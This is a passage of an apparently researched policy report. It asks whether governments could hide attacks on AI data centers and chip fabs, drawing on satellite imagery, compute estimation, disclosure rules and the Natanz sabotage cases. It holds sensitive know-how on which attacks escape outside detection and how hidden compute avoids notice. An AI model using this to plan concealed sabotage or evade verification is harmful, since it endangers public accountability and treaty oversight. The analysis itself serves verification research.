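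The American companies dispute part of this. Planet said it had verified that the wartime images were not from its satellites and that MizarVision was not a client. Vantor said it sold nothing to Chinese entities. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought MizarVision was buying many images from the operator of China's Jilin satellites, while MizarVision said it used both Western and Chinese suppliers. These statements may be compatible, because a customer can buy through a reseller and Hu was speaking about images from before the restrictions. If MizarVision lost its Western suppliers in March, it would have had good reason to buy more from Jilin's operator.

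Whatever the source of its images, MizarVision could publish them only because Beijing tolerated it. The company posts on Chinese social media and holds a certificate that firms need before they can supply the Chinese military. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspected that Beijing welcomed the publicity after failing to foresee the American operation that captured Venezuela's president in January. Fedasiuk pointed out that the Chinese state can benefit from private companies' work and still deny responsibility for it.

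In the Iran war, Chinese companies published pictures that American companies withheld, because China was not trying to protect an American secret. MizarVision would probably publish nothing about an attack that China had carried out, or about one on a Chinese data center that Beijing preferred not to discuss. Its work is good evidence that Washington can't cut off the supply of pictures alone, but little evidence that pictures would come out if both governments wanted to keep an attack secret.

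### Fabricated pictures

A government that can't block real pictures may still benefit if people stop believing them. DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined three fakes from the war's first month. A supposed satellite view of burning oil fields in Qatar still carried the watermark of Google's Gemini AI model. An account impersonating MizarVision posted a picture of a real Qatari refinery with plumes of smoke copied onto it, all at nearly the same stage of the explosion.

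The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted before-and-after pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar, and the post received more than 950,000 views. The site was actually an American naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the positions of the parked vehicles. In the "after" picture, the buildings had changed shape and the debris repeated itself, as AI-generated detail often does. But Iran had hit that base, and genuine Planet and Airbus images showed the damage. Someone who learned only that the picture was fake could easily have concluded that the attack had not happened.

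Investigators detect fakes mostly by comparison. They search for earlier copies of the picture, find the real place on an older satellite map and look for details that should have changed but didn't, such as the vehicles in Bahrain. They can also check, as Hu did with MizarVision's images, whether an imaging satellite was in the right part of the sky at the stated time. If none was, the picture is false or misdated. The most convincing check is a second company's image of the same place from about the same day.

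Automatic detectors help less than their scores suggest. One rated the Qatar oil-field picture 73 percent likely to be AI-generated, and DW warned that such tools also flag real images. Suppose, hypothetically, that one picture in ten is fake, and a detector flags 90 percent of the fakes and 10 percent of the real ones. In a thousand pictures, it would flag 90 fakes and 90 real ones, so half of its alarms would be wrong. A government could discredit a real picture just by citing one of these false alarms.

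The shortage of real images made the fakes more effective. DW reported that fabricated pictures were filling the gap the satellite companies had left, and the open-source analyst Brady Africk thought the problem was getting worse. Most people have rarely looked closely at a satellite image, so they are unlikely to notice a small change. In July Google decided to add AI-generated material to its satellite images, then paused the plan after journalists and human rights advocates objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*).

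Cutting off some images therefore makes the rest easier to discredit. The Post could trust Iran's pictures only because it had older Planet images and recent Copernicus ones to compare them with. Without such references, reporters would be unable to check a leaked picture of a wrecked building against independent images, and officials could call it a fake without making any fakes themselves.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could do it together

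Suppose China damages an American data center, or the United States a Chinese one, and neither government wants the public to know. Each could pressure its own satellite imagery companies without talking to the other. Washington could use contracts and licenses as leverage, and Beijing has at least as much influence over firms that serve its military.

Something close to this happened in the Iran war, when each government removed evidence that the other could not reach. The two were enemies with separate reasons, and they needed no agreement to do it. Iran imposed a severe internet blackout that limited the photographs and videos people could send abroad. By one measure, internet connections fell to 1 percent of normal. Meanwhile, American companies withheld the satellite images that investigators would have used to check whatever did get out. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Bellingcat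 investigator who was missing both kinds of evidence.

If American and Chinese companies withheld their images, most of the remaining detailed ones would come from Europe. Airbus sells pictures as sharp as Vantor's. ICEYE's radar images are sharper still, but the company does enough business in the United States that it has asked for a say in the House bill's rules, so Washington has some influence over it. South Korean and other suppliers would also remain. All of these companies mainly photograph what customers order, so coverage of a building that nobody suspected would be left to the coarser Copernicus satellites.

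The governments' ability to keep the secret would therefore depend heavily on the size of the damage. If a third of a large data hall collapsed, Copernicus would record it, and a 24-hour delay would make no difference because the wreckage would still be there the next day. To hide it, the EU would have to withhold images for weeks or months, until the company had rebuilt the hall. A three-meter hole in the roof would not show up in Copernicus images. The two governments would then have only a handful of companies to worry about, and a repair crew could finish before any of them received an order.

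The two governments could take some encouragement from Europe's record in 2026, when the EU did what Washington asked and later extended similar limits to land. But the July decision took 48 days, passed through a committee of all the member states, and appeared the next day in the EU's official journal with the coordinates attached. Such a slow and public process would be a poor way to hide an attack. Europe would also need a reason to agree. It justified the July decision by the risk that someone might use the images to threaten its interests or its allies' in the region, which was easy to believe during a war there. In peacetime, a request to withhold pictures of northern Virginia would make European officials wonder what had happened there.

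Journalists would also wonder about the missing images. Investigators who noticed a blank area on a map over Edwards Air Force Base found that the gap itself was informative. The Middle East restrictions concealed particular buildings fairly well because they covered a whole region already known to be at war. A similar blackout over part of the United States would cut off farmers, insurers and researchers, and draw attention to the place the government wanted people to ignore.

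The earlier model of when silence is advantageous can help estimate how much cutting off only some of the image suppliers might achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are eight independent suppliers, each with a 25 percent chance of exposing the attack, and that American and Chinese pressure removes six of them.

| Situation | Suppliers left | Chance that each exposes the attack | Overall chance of exposure |
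|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 8 | 25% | 90% |
| American and Chinese companies withhold images | 2 | 25% | 44% |
| The same, but a rumor sends buyers to the site | 2 | 60% | 84% |

In the earlier example, a democracy that had been attacked did better to disclose the attack once the chance of exposure passed about 71 percent. It would speak if there were no restrictions but stay quiet if six suppliers were gone, so two governments can make silence worthwhile without cutting off the supply completely. That silence is fragile, as the last row shows, because a worker's phone video, an unexplained outage or a blank square on the map could send customers to the two remaining suppliers, and the victim would again do better to speak.

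China could suppress phone videos more easily than the United States could, because its government controls the domestic internet closely, while an American president has no comparable power over what people post. An attack on a Chinese data center would therefore be easier to conceal jointly, at least if the damage is small or far from a city. Other states could also reveal the attack. Russia has its own satellites and might enjoy embarrassing both governments, though many people would distrust a Russian picture that no one else could confirm.

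The two governments might need to keep an attack secret only temporarily. In the spring, Planet's satellites kept photographing the Middle East, but software hid the images from customers. When the archive reopened, according to SatNews, researchers began finding craters and collapsed buildings around Isfahan and Bushehr in images that had been on file for months. Withholding the images had only delayed exposure. In Carson's theory, the dangerous period is when the public is angry and leaders have not yet decided what to do. A delay of a few weeks could outlast that period. The political damage would come later, when voters learned that their government had kept quiet about an attack and asked companies to hide the pictures.

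The supply of images may become harder to control. CJR reports that governments became more interested in having their own satellites after the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access in 2025 to imagery the American government had bought. Greer's nonprofit, Common Space, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid groups from a country outside American control, but it hasn't yet found the country or the money. Public satellites may not stay public, however. The Trump administration has withdrawn funding for the next satellite in Landsat, the American government's free imaging program, and told NASA to study whether private companies could take over the program.

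## What the public can see of data centers and chip factories

Withholding satellite pictures helps two governments hide an attack only if the pictures would have shown it. Missile damage to the roof of a giant data center in Texas would be easy to see. Pictures would not show malicious code in a few racks of computers in an office basement, and outsiders might not know the computers existed. Most AI computing lies between these extremes. Researchers who map data centers for other reasons have estimated how much of it they can find, and others have studied how a country could hide the rest.

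### Why large data centers stand out

A modern AI data center produces so much heat that its cooling equipment extends outside the building, usually as rows of boxes with fans on top. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, uses this equipment to distinguish them from warehouses and factories, according to its *Methodology*. It also looks for a row of backup generators along the walls and a substation that connects the site to the grid. American substations are open gray lots full of metal frames and cables. Chinese ones are often inside a building, though the cables still come out of it.

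These sites are also very large. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* deals with campuses of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, which often cover tens or hundreds of football fields. One megawatt can power roughly 800 American homes. Before building in the United States, a company has to apply for permits, which local governments often put online. The air-quality permit for the generators lists their number and capacity.

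Many people who watch these sites do so for reasons other than AI. In Memphis, Tennessee, officials had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center. Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center in spring 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Campaigners who count turbines because of air pollution would probably also notice a burned one.

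Satellite images show a data center's construction better than its operation. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed that parts of the foundations were still missing. Once a data center is finished, little changes on the outside from month to month except the cars in the parking lot.

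Satellite images can help show whether a finished building is running. A satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves colored fringes in the picture. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal satellite images that show a site starting up, often days or weeks before its operator announces it. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that SatVu also photographed heat leaking from a Bitcoin-mining center in Texas.

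These methods could reveal an attack that left the roof intact. If malicious code shut down a whole data hall, the fans would stop and the cooling equipment would go cold. But someone would have to order an image at the right time, and maintenance can also leave a hall cold. If the code spoiled a training run without stopping the computers, they would keep producing heat as usual.

### From cooling fans to computing capacity

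To estimate how much computing a site holds, Epoch AI first works out its IT power, the power that the computers themselves use. The researchers count the cooling units and estimate from their size and fans how much heat each can remove:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data center in Omaha, an estimate based on seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, put cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

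The next step, from power to computing, depends on the chips. So much is public about OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, that the estimate can run in both directions. Oracle owns the chips there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips in the first of eight buildings. Nvidia rates each chip at about 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch's method multiplies that by 1.74 to allow for the servers and networking around it:

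50,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.74 ≈ 104 megawatts

The site's developer, Crusoe, had reported 103 megawatts per building. One of these chips does the work of about two and a half H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing. The building therefore holds about 125,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 127,000 in the database. Eight such buildings come to 824 megawatts and about a million H100-equivalents. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight, "representing 618 megawatts", or 103 per building.

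Few sites offer so many ways to check an estimate. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a building estimated at 103 megawatts, that is a range of about 74 to 144 megawatts. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

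An error of 40 percent matters a lot when comparing two countries' computing power, but hardly at all when checking whether a building is still standing. For that, the date of the latest image matters more. The database has five high-resolution images of Abilene, and when Epoch AI updated the entry on November 1, the latest was from July 27. A crew could have repaired a damaged roof in those three months without any of the images showing it. Planet's daily images would probably show a large fire there, but not a small hole.

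### How much of the world's computing is on the map

Public coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites and 44 percent by September 2026. The estimate for December 3 was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database therefore leaves out perhaps half of the world's AI computing, much of which is probably in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody is trying to hide.

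Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese and attributes this to how little anyone can verify from open sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75 percent of recorded AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The table compares the database's three largest sites by power, all American, with three Chinese ones. The Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

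| Site | Country | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | United States | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | United States | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | United States | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 221 | 123,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 | 81,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 169 | 32,000 |

The last two sites use almost the same power, but the estimate for Horinger is two and a half times higher because the researchers assume that it uses Huawei's Ascend chips and that Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with American export controls. Satellite images cannot show which chips either site uses.

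The three Chinese sites together hold 236,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of those are in data centers abroad, which leaves roughly 1.8 million in China. On these figures, the three sites account for about 13 percent of the computing power in China, and probably less by now because Chinese companies have kept buying chips. The estimate's range is wide mainly because outsiders don't know how many chips smugglers have brought in or how much foreign computing power Chinese companies rent.

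The Horinger site in Inner Mongolia shows what outsiders can learn about a Chinese data center. Builders began clearing land after an official ceremony in October 2023. Epoch AI followed the site with seven high-resolution images and found that two of its three zones had enough cooling for AI. Spinning fans indicated that the first building was running by June 2025. In March 2026 another building had new cooling towers but no vapor above them, and a crane still stood over it. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

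Huawei and the local government had publicized the project, which helped the investigators. At Bayin Ulanqab, they can identify ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, only as a possible owner of the chips. The latest image of Zhangbei was almost seven months old when they updated that entry in July. These entries record how sites grow over months, so none would quickly reveal an attack.

### Chip factories

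Advanced fabs are even harder to hide than data centers, because there are so few of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest patterns. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Fabs are also among the few American industrial sites that draw 150 megawatts or more.

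Outsiders can find a chip factory more easily than they can work out what it makes. In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three plants in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen. It reported that Huawei ran one of them and intended to make advanced processors there for phones and AI. The images showed how fast the buildings had gone up since 2022, but the newspaper learned what was happening inside from people familiar with the project. Cooling equipment and substations show that a factory uses a lot of power, but no simple formula converts power use into a number of advanced chips.

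Estimates of output therefore rest mostly on other evidence, such as what a company has bought and sold. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. It also reported that Huawei was building its own chip factories.

Even very large equipment can stay secret inside a building that satellites photograph regularly. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor, but the public did not learn about it for most of a year, and the information came from people rather than images.

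Damage inside a fab can be just as hard to see, because chipmaking is so sensitive that small incidents can disrupt production. In August 2018 a computer virus brought in on a new machine halted production at several TSMC plants. TSMC announced it within days and said it would cost about 3 percent of that quarter's revenue. In March 2021 a fire at Renesas's chip plant in Naka, Japan, burned about 600 square meters of the clean room, only 5 percent of its area, but carmakers around the world had to plan for fewer chips.

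The TSMC plants would have looked normal from orbit, and the Naka fire would have been easy to miss once it was out. The public learned about both because the companies had customers waiting and shareholders to inform. Since an advanced chip takes about three months to make, a company trying to hide such damage might have some weeks before its customers noticed missing deliveries, or longer if it had finished chips in stock.

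### Computing that nobody has mapped

Research on verifying AI agreements gives some idea of how much computing a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably reveal a data center of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws roughly 10 megawatts. It would fit in about 2,000 square meters but would need an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so that much cooling on such a small building would look unusual. A data center with a tenth of the computing power would have cooling units like those of a hospital or a supermarket. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container.

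The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain because it comes from a single classifier, which found every data center above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, though hiding the larger number would be difficult. They use production figures to estimate a rough ceiling on how many chips could be hidden. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips made so far to an owner, and can probably trace much of the rest, which leaves around a million unaccounted for.

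Heat and power also make underground sites difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. But a state might generate that off the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce comparable amounts, and methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other digging. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed as another possible hiding place. At the time, nobody had seriously investigated how easily such sites could be detected, and it was unclear whether anyone could build them large enough to train frontier models.

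A developer could also spread training over many small sites that occasionally exchange results. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) finds that even 16 chips, with their cooling, use about as much electricity as 20 American homes, and do so around the clock. Utilities already look for loads like this. In British Columbia, BC Hydro used power-line readings to locate cannabis farms that were stealing electricity, each using about as much as the 16 chips, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

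Chips inside a larger business would not stand out on its electricity meter, so inspectors would have to visit. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding at least one site of a hidden network with 95 percent probability would take around 30,000 visits, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make in a year. Spreading a network across more sites makes each one harder to find but gives inspectors more chances to find one. As an invented example, suppose a network has 100 sites and inspectors check a random 3 percent of the places that could hold one. The chance that they miss every site is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, a research institute that favors such a pause, adds that a large network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of machines, and some of those technicians might report it.

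These findings are less useful for exposing an attack than for enforcing a treaty. Governments and the utilities they regulate control the meter readings, inspectors and most intelligence. Two governments that wanted to hide an attack could have all this evidence and publish none of it. The smallest data center the public can reliably find is probably well above 10 megawatts, because Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many below 100 megawatts. An attacker who destroyed one site in a network of 100 would remove about 1 percent of the network's computing power, and outsiders would have had no reason to photograph that site.

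### Who else would notice

Cloud customers are usually the first outsiders to notice damage, because their own services stop. The internet monitoring firm Netcraft counted about 3.6 million websites offline after a fire destroyed a data center belonging to the French company OVHcloud in Strasbourg in March 2021. The Amazon data centers that Iran struck in 2026 also served many customers. In China, a failure at Alibaba's cloud business in November 2023 disrupted the company's shopping and messaging apps, and users complained publicly within minutes.

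A data center used only for training, by contrast, may have a single customer. If a data hall at Abilene stopped working, OpenAI would know at once, but people using ChatGPT might notice nothing. Companies such as Cloudflare monitor internet traffic from outside and can often spot an outage before anyone announces it, but most of the traffic in a training run stays within the data center, so they have little to measure.

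Grid operators would notice a large site shutting down. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia made about 60 data centers switch to backup power at once, cutting demand on the grid by 1,500 megawatts. The public learned the details about six months later from a report by the organization that oversees the grid's reliability. One Abilene building draws about a fifteenth as much power. Utilities generally keep individual customers' readings confidential.

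Traders who bet on electricity prices also want to know which data centers are running. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* describes a drone flight over a data center in Oklahoma on July 15, 2026, which showed a hall operating at least two weeks before its reported startup date. Traders pay for this information so they can act on it before the rest of the market. They might keep a discovery to themselves for a few days, but they have no reason to protect a government's secret.

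Staff, contractors and firefighters would know about physical damage, and some would talk. Fewer people would know about a spoiled training run, and they might not find it unusual enough to tell a journalist. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training one of its Llama 3 models in 2024.

Insurers would want to know the cause of any damage, because many property policies exclude acts of war. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which the American government blamed on Russia, insurers cited this exclusion in refusing to pay the drug company Merck for losses of about $1.4 billion. Merck sued, and the dispute put details of the attack into public court records. An operator that wanted to keep an attack secret could avoid such a dispute by not filing a claim, but it would then bear the whole loss.

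Concealing an attack on a data center would also require replacing the equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find hidden data centers, since these need many specialized parts besides chips. The same suppliers would notice a sudden order for 50,000 chips and a new set of chillers. During a building boom, though, an operator could easily present the order as expansion.

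### What companies have to disclose

Companies listed in the United States must publicly report some cyberattacks. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a company that discovers a cybersecurity incident must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If it is, the company has four business days to publish a report on the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but it need not name the attacker. The rules also cover computers that a company uses but doesn't own, so a listed customer might have to report an attack on somebody else's data center.

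The government can delay the report. If the attorney general finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company can wait up to 30 days, and then up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify a final delay of up to 60 days. After those 120 days, the company needs an order from the SEC to wait longer. In April 2024, AT&T learned that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T published the news on July 12, twelve weeks after learning of the theft.

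The SEC has no four-day disclosure rule for physical attacks such as bombings. Stock exchanges do expect companies to announce important news promptly, and companies must not mislead their investors. But if a company judged that it could wait, the damage might first appear in its quarterly report, which large companies must file within 40 days of the quarter's end. An attack on the first day of a quarter could therefore stay out of the company's filings for about 130 days.

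The more profit a company makes, the larger the loss it can call immaterial. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an amount below 5 percent of profit may not matter, though SEC staff warn against relying on it alone. Microsoft earned about $124 billion before tax in the year to June 2025. Five percent of that is about $6 billion, more than the $3.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates one Abilene building cost, including its chips. But most investors would probably want to know that a foreign state had bombed a company's data center, however small the loss.

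The government could classify what it knew about the attacker, and SEC rules bar companies from including classified information in their reports. The fact that a private company's building had burned down would be harder to classify, because classification generally applies to information that the government produces or controls. A fire at a data center used for a secret military contract would be easier to conceal.

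Shareholders would learn much less from a Chinese operator. Huawei has no publicly traded shares, so it has no stock-market duty to report damage at Horinger. Alibaba and VNET are listed in New York, but as foreign companies they are exempt from the four-day rule and mostly give American investors information they have published elsewhere. SMIC, which has large state shareholders, is listed in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Chinese law requires listed companies to announce major events, but rules in force since July 2025 exempt state secrets and have no equivalent of the American 120-day limit. Beijing has wide discretion over what counts as a state secret.

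The Chinese state controls the country's internet and owns its main grid companies and largest insurers, so it could silence more of the people who noticed an attack.

### Attacks that outsiders could miss

Code that spoiled a training run without stopping the computers could go unnoticed at any site, including Abilene, because the building and its power demand would look the same. Even if the developer's staff discovered the sabotage, the company would have to disclose it only if its shares were publicly traded and the loss was material.

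Physical damage is easiest to miss at small sites. Outsiders probably don't know that a building using less than about 10 megawatts contains AI chips, so they would have no reason to connect a fire there with AI. The same is true of a larger site that a government has hidden, and its owner would also have a reason to stay quiet, as Syria had after the strike on Al Kibar.

Damage to a single hall on a large campus is harder to judge. If an Abilene building has four equal halls, each draws about 26 megawatts and cost roughly $1 billion. A fire confined to one hall would disable about 3 percent of the campus and might leave no mark on the roof. Oracle, OpenAI, the local fire department, the utility and probably an insurer would all know, and it seems very unlikely that all of them would stay silent for a year. At Horinger, the owner has no public shareholders, and most of the others who would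 know about a fire answer to the Chinese state. Outsiders could easily miss a fire there, in which case the United States could also keep quiet about it.

Contamination or malicious code could also stop part of a fab without leaving visible signs. TSMC's customers would notice when deliveries fell short, but if a Chinese fab supplied mainly Huawei, Huawei could have the same reasons as the manufacturer to say nothing.

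Governments could not expect to hide the destruction of a whole building at one of the largest American data center campuses. The projects that MAIM's supporters expect rivals to sabotage would most likely be at these campuses, so rivals would have the strongest incentive there to use cyberattacks instead of explosives.

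## Whether outsiders can tell an attack from an accident, and who was behind it

If fire destroyed a hall at a large American data center, the public would soon hear about it but might never learn whether someone had started it. Batteries ignite, transformers explode and software fails by accident. Two governments could therefore conceal an attack even if they could not hide the damage, as long as an accident remained a believable explanation.

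### What each kind of attack leaves behind

Missile and drone strikes are the easiest attacks to recognize, because very few accidents make craters. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* shows three small craters at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site, in an image from June 14, 2025. After the United States bombed the site eight days later, images showed a hole above the buried enrichment hall. Smaller strikes leave marks too. ABC News' *Satellite photos suggest Iran air defense radar struck in Isfahan* reports that Planet's images from April 2024 showed burn marks around an air-defense radar three days after an apparent Israeli attack. The burn marks could not show who had launched the weapon.

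Physical sabotage, such as a bomb inside a building, can do just as much visible damage, but so can a gas leak. Analysts can often distinguish an explosion from an ordinary fire in overhead images because an explosion throws debris a long way, but the images seldom show what caused the explosion.

Interference with the power supply may leave a burned transformer outdoors, or no mark at all. At an AI site, the cooling fans might stop, but they also stop during maintenance. A cyberattack may leave so little to see that outsiders do not know anything has happened. Outsiders can learn more if someone finds the malicious code, because researchers anywhere can copy it and study it for years. But the code can be misleading about who wrote it. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea imitated North Korean work, and the American and British governments later blamed Russian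 military intelligence.

| Kind of attack, most visible first | What outsiders could see | What they would still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Missile or drone strike | Craters, holes in roofs, weapon fragments, often video | Who launched it |
| Physical sabotage | Fire or blast damage, scattered debris | Whether it was an accident, then who did it |
| Interference with power | An outage, perhaps damaged equipment outdoors | Whether equipment failed by itself, what the outage damaged indoors, and who caused it |
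| Cyberattack | Often nothing until someone finds the code | Whether anything happened at all, then everything else |

This ranking has exceptions. For example, a burning substation is easier to photograph than a small bomb in a basement. The ranking also covers only how visible an attack is to outsiders, which is a poor guide to how soon they learn who was responsible.

### Three attacks on Natanz

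Natanz has suffered at least one attack of each kind in the table. The three covert ones came before the bombing of 2025.

The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, between 2007 and 2010, according to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021). No satellite could have photographed the damage, because the centrifuge halls are more than 50 feet underground, and even technicians standing next to a centrifuge may not see that it has broken until they remove its casing. The worm went undetected for three years, until a security company in Belarus found it in June 2010. Specialists in several countries then analyzed the code and worked out what kind of equipment it was meant to damage. The Iran Primer's *Mysterious Explosions Rock Iran* puts the number of damaged centrifuges in the hundreds. Iran acknowledged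 damage before the end of 2010. Suspicion quickly fell on the United States and Israel, and in June 2012 The New York Times published a detailed account of their joint operation, based on interviews with officials.

An American satellite that tracks fires detected the one from the explosion of July 2, 2020, almost at once, at about 2 a.m. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization spoke only of an "incident" at an "industrial shed" under construction. Two analysts, Fabian Hinz and David Albright, each identified the building that same day as a new centrifuge factory, according to Gambrell (2020) in *AP report*. Hinz used satellite images and an Iranian television program about the factory, and Albright's institute had followed its construction by satellite. A Planet image taken the next day, published with ClickOrlando's *Messages claiming Iran nuclear site fire deepen mystery* (2020), showed the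 damage. Iran told international inspectors that there had been a fire. But *Satellite Images Reveal Damage At Iranian Nuclear Facility* (Brumfiel, 2020) reports that commercial images showed debris hundreds of feet from the building, and Hinz concluded that something had very probably exploded inside.

Better pictures then made the cause less certain. On July 8, Albright's institute described a possible crater at one corner of the factory. A day later, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center*, combined a new image with earlier ones taken from other angles to get a three-dimensional view. The supposed crater now looked more like a pile of rubble, and the explosion seemed to have started just inside the building, perhaps near a gas pipe. They now had more possible causes to consider: an accident, a planted device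 or a cyberattack.

A claim of responsibility did little to show who was behind the explosion. The Cheetahs of the Homeland, a group no Iran expert had heard of, sent the claim to BBC Persian hours before Iranian state media reported the explosion. The timing suggests that the senders knew something, but BBC Persian warned that they might be foreign agents posing as Iranian dissidents. An unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence official told The New York Times that Israel was responsible. DFRLab's *What the Natanz explosion signaled to Iran's disinformation apparatus* (2020) reported that Israeli officials denied any involvement, but The Iran Primer says they did not deny it.

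Within a day of the explosion at its Natanz nuclear facility, Iran said that it knew the cause but would not reveal it for "security reasons". According to RFE/RL's *Iran Confirms Blast At Natanz Nuclear Facility Was 'Sabotage'*, Iran first officially called the explosion sabotage on August 23, 52 days after the event. Two weeks later it said it had identified the culprits.

The power failure at Natanz on April 11, 2021, left much less to photograph. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic agency, first called it an "accident" and later said that an explosion in a control room had done only minor structural damage, according to Punja, in *Power failure disrupts Iranian uranium enrichment activity at Natanz, sabotage suspected*. Albright told The Intercept that satellite images should reveal whether an explosion had destroyed a transformer or generator outdoors. The centrifuges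 were underground, where no outside camera could photograph them, and by the next day state television had shown no pictures of the site.

Outsiders therefore had to rely on indirect clues. Kamalvandi gave one interview from a hospital bed after falling about seven meters down a hole while visiting Natanz. Olli Heinonen, a former senior nuclear inspector, took this as a sign of serious damage, because nuclear plants do not normally have open holes that deep.

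Yet outsiders had a suspect within hours. *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage* (Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman, 2021), a New York Times article published the same day, cited unnamed American and Israeli intelligence officials who attributed the blackout to Israel. Those officials described an explosion, while Israeli media reported an Israeli cyberattack, so the sources agreed that Israel was responsible but did not yet agree on the method. On April 12, Iran's foreign ministry also blamed Israel, as Associated Press' *Iran blames Israel for sabotage at Natanz nuclear site* (2021) reported. Five days later, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Names Suspect In Natanz Centrifuge Attack*, Iranian state television named an Iranian suspect who had left the country but did not explain how he might have got into the site.

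| Event | Date | Exposure | Attribution | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 2007 to 2010 | June 2010 | June 2012, from officials | Iran in 2010; no formal statement by the United States or Israel |
| Explosion | July 2, 2020 | July 2, 2020 | July 2020, from one unnamed official | Iran on August 23, 2020; an Israeli hint in June 2021 |
| Power failure | April 11, 2021 | April 11, 2021 | April 11, 2021, from unnamed officials | Iran on April 11, 2021; an Israeli hint in June 2021 |

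Yossi Cohen, the outgoing head of Israel's Mossad intelligence agency, hinted that Israel had attacked Iran's nuclear assets. Euronews' *Mossad's ex-chief hints Israel attacked Iran's nuclear assets* (2021) called this the closest acknowledgment yet.

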